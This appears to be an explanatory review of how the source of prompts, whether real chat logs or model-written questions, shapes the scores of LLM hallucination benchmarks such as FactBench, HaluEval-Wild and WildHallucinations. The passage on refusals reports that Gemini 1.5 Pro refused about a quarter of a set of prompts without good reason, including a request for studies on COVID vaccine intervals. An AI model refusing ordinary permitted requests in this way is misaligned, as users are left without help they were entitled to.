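# Real and Model-Written Prompts in Hallucination Benchmarks: How the Source of the Questions Changes Measured Factuality

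## What a factuality score measures and why it depends on the prompts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. They misdate events, credit people with awards they never won and describe shops that do not exist. Researchers use factuality benchmarks to measure how often this happens. A factuality benchmark consists of a set of prompts, which are the questions or requests given to the model, and a checker, which is the procedure that judges the answers. The checker is usually a second language model with access to web search. The resulting score might be the percentage of the model's claims that the evidence supported, such as 72%.

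The prompts can come from people's conversations with chatbots, a company's usage records, web forums, human test-writers or another language model. The same model can score very differently depending on the source. Part of the difference may come from the source itself, and the rest from the topics that happen to dominate it, the way the builder picked the prompts, faulty questions or the checker. To separate these causes, we need to know how the score is produced.

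### Scoring a long answer

Ask a model for a biography and it may return 150 words in which truth and error sit side by side. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so even a single sentence is too coarse a unit for a verdict of right or wrong. They split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and trained as a chemist" gives three of them: the town, the year and the training. A judge then compares each fact with a chosen body of evidence, in their case Wikipedia. The factual precision of one answer is

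precision = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

and the model's score is the average of this number over all the prompts that the model answers. In one illustration two answers that an all-or-nothing rule would both mark as zero come out at 66.7% and 10.0%.

The method rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of it, restates: whether the evidence supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact counts equally, and the evidence does not contradict itself. The second is untrue outside a test, because the method penalizes a wrong drug dose and a wrong year of birth equally, though the wrong dose can do more harm. Biographies meet the assumptions fairly well, which is why Min and colleagues chose them, but a comparison of two graphics cards or a plan for a week in Lisbon does not.

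Later checkers are designed to handle such requests. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, those about an event or state that evidence could settle, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It uses each claim as a Google search query, collects up to ten results, and has a language model compare the claim with them. A claim is supported if the results back every part of it, contradicted if they conflict with any part, and inconclusive (or "undecidable" in other papers) if they leave some part unresolved or conflict with each other.

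The undecidable claims are far from a small remainder. When human annotators labelled 320 claims in this way, 55% came out as supported, 2.8% as contradicted and about 42% as inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into a single "unsupported" class, so most of what their metric counts against a model is material that a search failed to settle. They concede that it is hard to say whether such a claim is a hallucination at all. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, keep the groups apart and give an undecidable claim half the weight of an unsupported one:

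hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) ÷ √(all verifiable claims)

The square root keeps the many correct statements in a long answer from masking its errors. It also means that the result is not a percentage and can exceed 1.

These choices can greatly change an answer's score. Suppose an answer contains 25 verifiable claims, and the evidence supports 18, contradicts 2 and leaves 5 unresolved. Its precision is 18 ÷ 25 = 72%. Its hallucination rate per claim is 28% if the unresolved claims count as errors and 8% if only the contradicted ones do. Its score under the FactBench formula is (2 + 2.5) ÷ 5 = 0.9.

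Precision takes no account of what an answer leaves out, and a model can raise it by writing less. Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. For an open question nobody has the full list of those facts, so Song and colleagues adopt a substitute from SAFE, an earlier search-based checker: a number K of supported claims that is enough for full recall. Recall is then the number of supported claims divided by K, with a ceiling of 100%. F1@K combines the two:

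F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and is zero for an answer with no supported claim. With K at 24, the invented answer and two rivals fare as follows.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer above | 25 | 18 | 72% | 75% | 73.5% |
| A terse one | 6 | 6 | 100% | 25% | 40.0% |
| A very long one | 60 | 36 | 60% | 100% | 75.0% |

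The long answer scores slightly higher, even though it has 24 unsupported claims and the first has 7. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours length and say it is debatable whether longer answers are always better. Their K is the median number of claims that they extracted from the answers of all the tested models on one kind of prompt. K was 32 for requests that GPT-4 had written to draw out long factual answers and 11 for prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. K therefore depends on the prompts and on which other models are in the test. Adding a few models whose answers contain many claims could raise K and lower the other models' recall.

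A hallucination rate can also be the proportion of answers that contain at least one false claim. HaluEval 2.0, an earlier benchmark described in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), reports both this rate and the proportion of false statements within each answer. If ten answers contain 20 claims each and every answer has exactly one false claim, the rate is 5% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by answer.

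### Short questions with one reference answer

Many benchmarks avoid most of this by using short questions that have one agreed answer. SimpleQA, a test of this kind that Bang and colleagues discuss, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It reports the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those the model attempted. A model that gets 45 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 25 scores 45% on the first measure and 60% on the second.

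Short answers are easier to grade and leave less room for dispute, because the grader doesn't have to extract claims or rely on a web search that could go wrong. But they cover less. The builder of a short question decides which fact to test, whereas in a long answer the model chooses its own facts and may keep to safe ones or move on to topics it knows little about. Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of the biographies for every model they examined, and they warn that testing only short answers may miss such errors.

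Refusals complicate scoring in both formats. Min and colleagues' average excludes the prompts that a model declines. InstructGPT answered 99.5% of their biography requests and ChatGPT 85.8%, so the two scores cover somewhat different sets of people. If ChatGPT declined mainly requests about obscure people, its score is based on easier prompts.

### A score is an average over prompts

Whatever the format, the last step is nearly always an average in which each prompt counts once. If the prompts fall into topics, the same average takes this form:

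error = sum over topics of (share of prompts on the topic) × (error rate on the topic)

If a model errs on 5% of encyclopedic facts, 10% of practical advice and 30% of obscure subjects, it can get different factuality scores on two prompt sets that differ only in their mix of these three categories.

| | Encyclopedic facts | Practical advice | Obscure subjects | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
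| The model's error rate | 5% | 10% | 30% | |
| Shares in the first set | 80% | 15% | 5% | 7.0% |
| Shares in the second set | 30% | 40% | 30% | 14.5% |

The three topics contribute 4.0, 1.5 and 1.5 points to the error rate in the first set, and 1.5, 4.0 and 9.0 points in the second. The total roughly doubles, from 7.0% to 14.5%, although the model is the same. Both figures are correct because each describes its own mix of prompts.

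Real gaps between topics can be wider than the invented ones. In Min and colleagues' test, every prompt was "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and ChatGPT's precision dropped from 80% to 16% as the people became less well known. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the levels are out of date, but the result still shows how far a score can move when the wording of the prompt stays the same. The 183 names in the human-checked part came evenly from a set of categories, not in proportion to how often people ask about each category, so ChatGPT's overall precision of 58.3% describes that even mix.

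The formula can also help explain why the overall error rate differs between two prompt sources. The gap can come from the topic shares, from the error rates within topics, or from both. Applying the first set's shares to the second set's error rates removes the part due to the topic mix. In the example, this brings 14.5% back to 7.0% and closes the gap. Any gap that remains has another cause, perhaps the phrasing of the prompts, their difficulty within the topic, or mistakes in them. The calculation is limited by the topic labels, because "practical advice" may be harder in one source than in another.

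### Where prompts come from and what they are for

The sources in common use are these:

- Public chat logs hold prompts that real users typed to a chatbot for purposes of their own, which researchers call in-the-wild prompts; FactBench draws on one such log, LMSYS-Chat-1M.
- Company traffic is the same kind of material from a firm's own product, which outsiders can rarely inspect.
- Community forums such as Reddit's r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians supply questions that people put to other people.
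- Human writers compose questions for the test itself, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, did, or fill a template with names.
- Language models write prompts on instruction, with or without a source document to work from, and a model in this role is the benchmark's generator.

No source of prompts is best for every purpose, so a benchmark builder first has to decide whether the score should estimate the error rate users encounter, expose weaknesses, or rank models against each other.

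Estimating how factual a model's answers are for its users is the most demanding of these aims. The builder must define a target population, meaning all the real or possible prompts the score should describe, such as every English question that reaches a medical assistant in a month. The prompts must then be a random sample of that population, or the builder must know the topic shares well enough to correct for them. Easy and dull prompts have to stay in, because users ask them. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that weighting all prompts equally, as is usual, assumes such a sample, although the population is rarely well defined. *MixEval* (2024) compared the topics of benchmark questions with those of real web queries and concluded that benchmarks are biased away from what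 people ask.

The size of the resulting error is hard to know in general, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calculates it for an idealised case. The paper divides the space of tasks into regions of unequal size and assumes that a model's error grows with the size of the region. Users land in large regions more often than in small ones. A benchmark that tests every region once doesn't account for this, and in the paper's baseline case it makes average reliability look twice as good as users find it. The factor of two depends on the paper's mathematical assumptions and shouldn't be applied to a real product, but the remedy still applies. Where usage data exist, each domain's score can be weighted by how much users are exposed to it, which is the weighted average above with real shares.

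To find weaknesses efficiently, benchmark builders pick prompts on which models do badly. If a model fails on 5% of ordinary prompts, a random thousand yields only about 50 failures to study. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues narrowed their chat log to about 4,200 candidates and kept the thousand or so that had drawn the worst answers, in fixed proportions for stronger and weaker models. Such a set is also useful for checking whether a new model has fixed known faults. But a 30% error rate on it does not mean that users meet errors 30% of the time, even though every prompt came from a real user.

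Ranking models requires less of a prompt set than estimating their error rates, because only the order matters. All the models must be tested on the same prompts. Prompts that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't affect the order, and a set filtered against one of the models is unfair to that model. The topic mix can still change which model ranks first if the models have different strengths. For example, a second model with error rates of 7%, 10% and 20% on the three topics in the table would have a higher overall error rate than the table's model on the first set (8.1% against 7.0%) but a lower one on the second (12.1% against 14.5%).

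The evidence is mixed on how often this happens in practice. Ailem and colleagues reweighted the prompts of established benchmarks in several ways, some based on clusters of prompts where models tended to succeed or fail together and some drawn at random. This changed scores by up to 10% and a model's rank by up to five places out of 14. The benchmarks tested inference, common sense and summarisation, and the models were no newer than the GPT-4 generation. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) tried three weightings of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions, and found that the scores changed but the ranking stayed the same. One weighting counted every subject equally, another counted every question equally, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects.

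The two results are compatible. The MMLU weightings changed the mix of subjects only modestly, and the leading model was about ten points ahead of the second under all of them, a lead that such changes were unlikely to overturn. Ailem and colleagues allowed much stranger mixes. A large lead probably survives most reasonable choices of prompts, though a narrow one may not. Neither study is strong evidence about factuality in particular. Song and colleagues' comparison of 16 models is more relevant, and there the order of the models on one kind of prompt did not necessarily hold on another.

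### Truthfulness, factuality and hallucination

The differences between these three words affect which prompts make sense, but researchers use the words loosely. For example, different authors have cited TruthfulQA as a test of each one.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, designed so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that the model repeats because people often write it. They tested draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human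 participant with internet access.

Surprisingly, larger models did worse than smaller ones. One possible explanation was that the questions exploited some quirk of wording. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, keeping its form but turning it into ordinary trivia or common sense. The larger models did better on these matched controls. Since the form stayed the same, the misconceptions targeted by the original questions are the more likely cause of the larger models' lower scores. The reversal clearly shows that a factuality score depends on both the model and the prompts. Lin and colleagues also noted that they had not collected the questions from a deployed system, so the scores might overstate or understate truthfulness in one.

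Truthfulness in their sense means not asserting anything false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would score 100%. They therefore also rated whether answers were informative, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

Bang and colleagues distinguish factuality from hallucination. They define factuality as correctness against an established outside source, and hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or the text in the prompt. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, the answer is out of date and so not factual, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true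 but is still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

By this standard, TruthfulQA tests factuality. The falsehoods it provokes come from the training data, so a model that repeats them is consistent with its source, and the answers to several questions change over time. Bang and colleagues also dispute the quality of the benchmark. They examined Llama 3.1 405B's answers on a popular multiple-choice version of the test, which treats the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. More than 200 answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the set, could have been factually correct. Some reference answers were also doubtful. For example, the reference answer on cannabis is that recreational use is illegal in every Asian country, which was untrue for a while after Thailand decriminalised it.

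Much of this criticism concerns the multiple-choice scoring and does not affect the 2021 results, which relied on human judgement of full answers. The doubtful reference answers do affect those results, though probably not by much, since an outside validator in 2021 disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100. The distinction between factuality and hallucination is sound but hard to apply, because few outsiders can inspect a model's training data. Even Bang and colleagues' own generated questions use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. Most published hallucination rates, like FactBench's hallucination score, come from comparing answers with the web, so under this distinction they measure factuality.

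The distinction affects which prompts can be used. A factuality benchmark can include questions about last week's news. A test of hallucination in the narrow sense is limited to questions about what the model could have learned, questions about what the prompt contains, and questions about things that do not exist, which check whether the model makes something up.

### The source of a prompt and the source of the false text

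Another possible source of confusion is a related group of datasets that test hallucination detectors, which are programs that flag false or unsupported passages. These datasets need examples of false text, and Belikova and Rykov (2026) classify them in their study *Mycelium* by how that text was produced. In natural datasets, a model did its ordinary task and annotators found the errors afterwards. In semi-natural datasets, the model made the errors itself, but the builders arranged or selected the conditions to make errors more likely. In synthetic datasets, the builders produced the errors or the misleading evidence directly, for instance by altering correct sentences.

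This classification is separate from the source of the prompts. HaluEval-Wild consists of real user queries, but Belikova and Rykov class it as semi-natural because its builders chose queries likely to cause model errors. If GPT-4 writes plain questions and another model answers them normally, the prompts are model-written but the errors are natural by the study's definition. A dataset label such as "real" or "synthetic" could therefore describe either the questions or the errors.

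Belikova and Rykov warn against treating semi-natural sets as unbiased samples of a task, and against assuming that a detector that does well on synthetic errors will do as well on the errors models make on their own. In their view, a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. Two such scores are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in what they count as an error, the unit they label, the metric and the mix of examples.

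## Taking prompts from public chat logs

Researchers have published several large logs of conversations between people and chatbots. Prompts taken from these logs are in the users' own words and cover subjects that a benchmark designer would be unlikely to list. FActScore contains only requests for biographies, and LongFact, whose prompts a language model wrote, covers 38 topics that its makers chose. The logs contain requests for restaurants in Fuzhou and advice on graphics cards, and they mention a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA and a driving school called Jeyam.

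Users also phrase things differently from test designers. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people interact with chatbots, notes that one log contains ambiguous requests and prompts that switch between languages. How many such prompts end up in a benchmark depends on the log and on what the benchmark's builder removes.

### Whose questions the logs hold

Three factuality benchmarks from 2024 each draw on a different log. FactBench uses LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of one million conversations with 25 models, from 210,000 IP addresses. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (*LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023) collected the conversations from two of their own websites. One was a demo of Vicuna, an open model, and the other was Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of different models.

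WildHallucinations uses *WildChat*, a log of conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to be recorded anonymously. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the log has 1,039,785 conversations from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

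HaluEval-Wild takes its prompts from ShareGPT, a website where people could publicly post their ChatGPT conversations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes how the makers of Vicuna collected these posts through the site's public interface to train their model. The copy used for HaluEval-Wild has about 100,000 conversations.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ShareGPT are not representative samples of chatbot users. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat exclude people who used ChatGPT only through OpenAI's site or app. WildChat also excludes anyone who objected to having their chats recorded, so it probably has fewer questions about illness, money and confidential work. ShareGPT includes ordinary ChatGPT users, but only the conversations they thought worth sharing.

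Some prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M also look like tests, since people visit Chatbot Arena to compare models, whereas an in-the-wild prompt is supposed to serve the user's own purpose. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the log's English prompts by topic, the 50 densest groups included arithmetic problems about apples and other fruit, logic puzzles and requests for bomb-making instructions. A few heavy users can also skew the mix of topics. Some sent thousands of identical prompts, and eight of the 50 groups concern chemical companies or chemical production, which is hard to explain as a widespread public interest.

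The logs also differ in topic. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing them, found the same chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while WildChat had more creative writing overall and a cluster of people writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Two benchmarks could therefore both use real user prompts but draw them from quite different mixes of topics.

FactBench and WildHallucinations also keep only the English conversations in WildChat, which number 478,498, or 46% of the total. This filter may change what the prompts ask for. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted WildChat conversations by use and found that the main use was search in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, but a category it calls "Support" in English, German and Japanese. The paper cautions that a log of volunteers using a free service may not reflect real usage across languages.

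### From 294,333 prompts to 1,000

FactBench is the best documented of the three benchmarks, so we can see what each selection step removed. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took the first message of each English conversation and required at least 32 characters, which excluded follow-up questions and very short ones ("Who is Ada Lovelace?" has 20 characters). Of the 516,771 distinct prompts that remained, they removed the 30.9% that the log's publishers had anonymized and another 12.1% as duplicates. Anonymizing usually masks names, so removing the anonymized prompts probably eliminated many questions about particular people. The table starts from the cleaned set.

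| Step | Prompts left | Share of the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned English prompts | 294,333 | 100% |
| Remove outliers by clustering | 151,631 | 51.5% |
| Keep prompts with verifiable answers | about 70,000 | 24% |
| Keep prompts with high usefulness marks | about 4,200 | 1.4% |
| Keep the highest hallucination scores | 1,000 | 0.34% |

The clustering step groups prompts by meaning. One program converts each prompt into a list of numbers, placing prompts with similar meanings close together, and a second program finds dense regions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at 100 prompts. Prompts with too few neighbours counted as outliers, and 142,702 prompts (48.5%) did. In the earlier version of their paper, they say they dropped these to remove "overly-specific prompts referring to niche user requests".

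Discarding outliers is a serious loss for a benchmark whose main appeal is that its prompts come from real use. One of the best reasons for using a log is that it contains questions nobody would have invented, and a question that only one person asked is the most likely to be an outlier. The step does remove a good deal of rubbish, and it lets the builders describe the rest as 382 topics. But it also means that FactBench provides little evidence about how models handle rare requests, where they may well perform worst.

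The verifiability step is easier to defend, because it removes requests for things like poems, role-play, translation and code, which don't belong in this sort of test. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, sorted the prompts into requests for facts about the world, requests to stick to a supplied text, and everything else. Only the first group, 45.8% of the prompts, stayed. The proportion varied widely by topic. About three quarters of the prompts in the travel-planning cluster passed, as did nearly all of the requests to introduce Chinese chemical companies, but none of the prompts in one cluster of Python tasks did.

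Next, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each scored every remaining prompt from 0 to 5 on clarity, generalizability, relevance to a broad audience and feasibility. The average had to reach 4, 4.5 or 5, depending on which model had answered the prompt. The published formula adds the two models' scores together, which would give a maximum of 10, but these thresholds only make sense if the maximum is 5. About 94% of the 70,000 prompts failed.

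A worked example in the instructions to the two models shows how strict this is. A user asks why Los Angeles has so many kinds of palm tree and whether they are native. The question gets 4 for clarity, 2 for generalizability, 3 for relevance and 5 for feasibility, an average of 3.5. This factual question would miss even the lowest threshold, although a checker could look up the answer. Specific requests lose marks for generalizability and relevance, even though clustering has already removed the most unusual ones. The feasibility mark excludes anything that needs live data, such as today's weather.

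In the last step, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked the answers that the chatbots in the log had given to the 4,200 candidate prompts, and kept the thousand prompts whose answers had the highest hallucination scores. They then removed out-of-scope prompts by hand. This step removes about three quarters of the candidates, a far smaller fraction than filtering by usefulness marks removes, but it affects the error rate most directly.

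Travel itineraries are the most common topic in the finished set, at 8.9% of the prompts, followed by medical questions (6.5%) and recipes (4.9%). Graphics cards and video game comparisons each account for 2.1%. These are plausible everyday requests, and few designers of a knowledge test would have given travel the largest share. But the percentages describe only the prompts left after four rounds of selection, so they are not a reliable guide to the topics in the log, and even less so to chatbot use in general.

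### Why the hallucination score favours prompts with long answers

The score used to pick the final thousand prompts comes from a checker called VERIFY, which uses Llama 3 70B to split an answer into units and label each one as a fact, claim, instruction, question or something else. VERIFY keeps the facts and claims, rewrites them to make sense on their own, and runs up to five rounds of Google searches on each. The model then labels each one as supported, unsupported or undecidable. As before, the score H is the number of unsupported units plus half the number of undecidable ones, divided by the square root of the total number of verifiable units.

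Some evidence supports the weight of 0.5. Two annotators manually checked 570 undecidable claims and found that 57% were factual, so a little less than half were false. The factual share was 68.4% for GPT-4o and 51.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, so a weight of 0.5 is about right for the Llama model but penalizes GPT-4o rather too heavily.

The square root is more of a problem. Suppose an answer has 20 verifiable claims, of which 3 are unsupported and 4 undecidable. Its score is (3 + 2) ÷ √20 = 1.12. A longer answer with 80 claims in the same proportions, 12 unsupported and 16 undecidable, scores (12 + 8) ÷ √80 = 2.24, which is twice as high even though the answer is just as accurate per claim.

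The reason becomes clear if we rewrite the formula. Let V be the number of verifiable claims, and let e be the weighted error share, which is the unsupported claims plus half the undecidable ones, divided by V. Then

H = e × √V

and quadrupling the length doubles the score. In the example e is 25% for both answers. For the short answer to reach 2.24, its weighted error share would have to be 50%.

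The formula penalizes long answers on the leaderboard, where a high score is bad for a model. A high score also gets a prompt into the benchmark, so selection favors prompts that draw long answers. At the same error rate, a request that draws out eighty claims is more likely to be selected than one that draws out twenty. Travel itineraries usually call for long lists of places, prices and opening times, which may partly explain why they come first among the topics. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted the score to stay sensitive to errors in long answers, which is reasonable, since a reader of the longer answer meets four times as many errors. But someone building a benchmark from the prompts with the highest error rate per claim would have to divide by V instead.

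They did test the formula's other free choice, the weight of undecidable claims, by changing it in steps of 0.1 without varying the square root. At least 91% of the selected prompts stayed the same from one step to the next, and 96.2% did so between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Scores by tier

FactBench sorts its prompts into Hard, Moderate and Easy tiers by which chatbot answered them in the log, not by how difficult anyone judged the questions to be. The 532 Hard prompts come from conversations with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 1 and Claude 2. The 332 Moderate prompts come from a middle group, and the 136 Easy ones come from weaker models, above all Vicuna-13B. The version of the paper that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025 gives results for seven models, all released in 2024. Each cell shows factual precision and then the hallucination score.

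| Model | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.65% / 0.64 | 80.72% / 0.50 | 91.63% / 0.26 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 75.19% / 0.67 | 79.97% / 0.52 | 92.00% / 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.95% / 0.65 | 79.92% / 0.54 | 89.61% / 0.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.78% / 0.68 | 78.02% / 0.57 | 89.86% / 0.31 |
| Command R+ | 73.15% / 0.71 | 80.71% / 0.52 | 91.65% / 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.07% / 0.89 | 75.76% / 0.71 | 89.30% / 0.33 |
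| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.59% / 0.93 | 75.05% / 0.70 | 86.57% / 0.40 |

GPT-4o's precision falls by 16 points from the Easy tier to the Hard tier, where the best and worst models are only 7 points apart. So the choice of tier affects precision more here than the choice among these seven models, even though both tiers' prompts come from the same log and the same checker judges the responses.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the gap to how they chose the prompts. A question that Vicuna-13B got wrong may be easy for GPT-4o, while one that GPT-4 got wrong is more likely to be hard for GPT-4o too. This probably explains most of the gap. However, the tiers also had different usefulness thresholds and may differ in topic, so the 16-point gap does not measure difficulty alone.

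The proportions of the tiers also matter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report how many of the log's prompts went to each group of models.

| Tier | Prompts in the log | Candidates kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 15,499 | 2,205 | 14.2% |
| Moderate | 30,613 | 1,435 | 4.7% |
| Easy | 195,641 | 542 | 0.3% |

A prompt was about fifty times as likely to become a candidate for FactBench if one of the strongest models had answered it. GPT-4o's precision is about 80% when the tiers are weighted by their sizes in FactBench, but it would be about 89% if they were weighted by their sizes in the log. The 89% is still too low as an estimate for the log, because FactBench includes only the prompts with the worst answers in each tier.

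The choice of checker can change the score even more. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran three other checking methods on GPT-4o's answers to the Hard prompts, precision ranged from 57.09% with FActScore to 87.43% with FactCheck-GPT. FActScore looks for evidence in Wikipedia, which has little information relevant to many of these requests. FactCheck-GPT uses its own language model's knowledge when a search finds nothing, so it accepts more claims. A precision of 76% on FactBench is therefore comparable only with other scores from the same checker, although precision falls from the Easy tier to the Hard one under all four methods.

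The table also omits refusals, because precision covers only the prompts a model answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly 10% of the Hard prompts. Some of these refusals were sensible. For example, when prompted to recommend restaurants in Fuzhou, Gemini replied with questions about cuisine and budget, while GPT-4o produced a list that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe as fully hallucinated. But they judged a quarter of Gemini's refusals unjustified, including one where it treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccines as a request for medical advice.

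### Queries that made one model fail

Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) filtered ShareGPT differently in *HaluEval-Wild*. They had noticed that ChatGPT often used phrases like "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI language model" when a request was beyond its abilities. Searching for such phrases gave them 4,270 queries, which they combined with an equal number of ordinary queries to train a classifier. The classifier was 81.4% accurate on held-out examples, and it flagged 8,067 queries in the whole log as likely to be difficult.

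GPT-4 sorted the flagged queries into five types, and human experts checked the sorting:

- requests for information the model cannot have, such as live data
- complex reasoning, including hard mathematics and programming
- requests for illegal, offensive or biased content
- requests for images, sound or other things a text model cannot handle
- confused queries, including nonsense and false statements

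To make sure the queries were hard enough, Zhu and colleagues gave them to Alpaca, an early and fairly weak open model, and discarded any it answered without hallucinating. They continued until they had 100 queries of each type.

GPT-4 also judged the answers, comparing each with a reference answer it had written using five web passages. An answer passed if it agreed with the reference or stated that the model could not do what the user wanted. The hallucination rate, the share of answers that failed, was 18.64% for GPT-4 Turbo, 35.47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 60.36% for the 70B version of Llama 2 Chat and 99.20% for Alpaca.

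Alpaca's result is almost uninformative, since every query was included because Alpaca had failed on it. The comparison among the other models is more informative, because the final filter relied on Alpaca's failures alone, but it isn't neutral. The search started from ChatGPT's own hedged replies, Zhu and colleagues built the classifier on a Llama 2 model, and GPT-4 sorted the queries, so several of the tested models, or close relatives of them, influenced the set. The averages also depend heavily on the decision to include 100 queries of each type. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 9% on requests for images and sound and 33% on complex reasoning, and a different mix could have given any average between the two.

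HaluEval-Wild is probably also more a test of whether models admit their limits than of how often they misstate facts. Its filter started from phrases ChatGPT used when it declined or hedged, and the queries that draw such replies are often impossible, improper or difficult to reason about. A confident but false biography would contain none of these phrases. The classifier might catch some queries that lead to such answers, but it was not trained specifically to find them. Experts also checked 20 of the benchmark's reference answers and found a hallucination in one (5%). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on challenging queries may not represent everyday use.

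### Real subjects in a uniform request

A third approach keeps the subject of the user's prompt and discards its wording. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to extract proper nouns from the non-toxic English messages in WildChat. GPT-4o then checked the list and removed names with several meanings. The researchers collected the top ten Google results for each remaining name and dropped any name left without a usable page, which gave them 7,919 entities. They gave every model the same request to say, in a paragraph, what it knew about each entity.

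The design is close to FActScore's, which also puts names into a fixed sentence, except that the names come from users' conversations. Because the wording is fixed, if a model does worse on finance than on geography, the phrasing cannot be the cause. But the fixed wording also changes what is being measured. Someone who mentions a piece of software may want help fixing an error, while the benchmark tests whether the model can describe the software. Each entity also counts only once, however many users mentioned it. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model needs knowledge of the entities in a query to answer it factually. That seems right, though a model might describe a program correctly and still give bad advice about it.

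WildHallucinations tested 15 models from 2024 or earlier and measured the share of their claims that the web pages supported, excluding responses in which the model declined to answer. Four of the models show the pattern.

| Model | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance | All entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 92.3% |
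| Llama 3 70B | 81.5% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 81.6% | 75.1% |

Mistral 7B's score varies by 27 points across topics, and GPT-4o's by about 6, even when the wording is held constant. The topic also affects which model ranks first. GPT-4o beats Claude 3 Haiku on culture, geography and computing, but Haiku is ahead overall because it leads on questions about people, one of the largest categories.

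Haiku leads partly because it declined to answer more often. It responded for only 72.59% of the entities, while GPT-4o responded for 95.49%. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the top five models on the 5,891 entities that all of them had described. On this set, 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, versus 93.7% of Haiku's. On a stricter measure, which credits a paragraph only if the checker finds support for every claim in it, GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

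For 52% of the entities, the evidence that Zhao and colleagues collected included no Wikipedia page. On the strict measure, all eight models they compared did worse on these entities than on the others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops, but even Command R and Command R+, which could search the web while answering, did worse. If users ask about such subjects as often as the 52% figure suggests, a benchmark that takes all its subjects from Wikipedia will make models look more factual than their users find them.

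The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, subjects without a Wikipedia page are likely to be more obscure, and Zhao and colleagues found separately that the models without web search did worse on rarer names, so the missing page may just be a sign of rarity. Second, the checker may find less evidence for such subjects and mark true claims as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the unsupported claims for 50 entities and found that 19% to 27% of those claims, depending on the model, were not the model's mistakes. They pooled entities with and without Wikipedia pages, so the review can't show whether the checker was less accurate for one group.

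The direction of the result is still quite believable, and the selection probably understates the problem. It excluded names with several meanings and names with no usable web page, which would have been among the hardest subjects to describe. FactBench's clustering step likely removes many obscure subjects of the kind that WildHallucinations shows to be difficult.

### Newer logs and older questions

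None of these results describes current models. Other researchers have since run newer models on FactBench and found faults in some of its prompts. The prompts are also ageing, since the questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023 at the latest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues plan to add prompts every year from new releases of that log and eventually from WildChat. They would replace old prompts with new ones on the same topics and retest the remaining old prompts on current models to check that they are still difficult.

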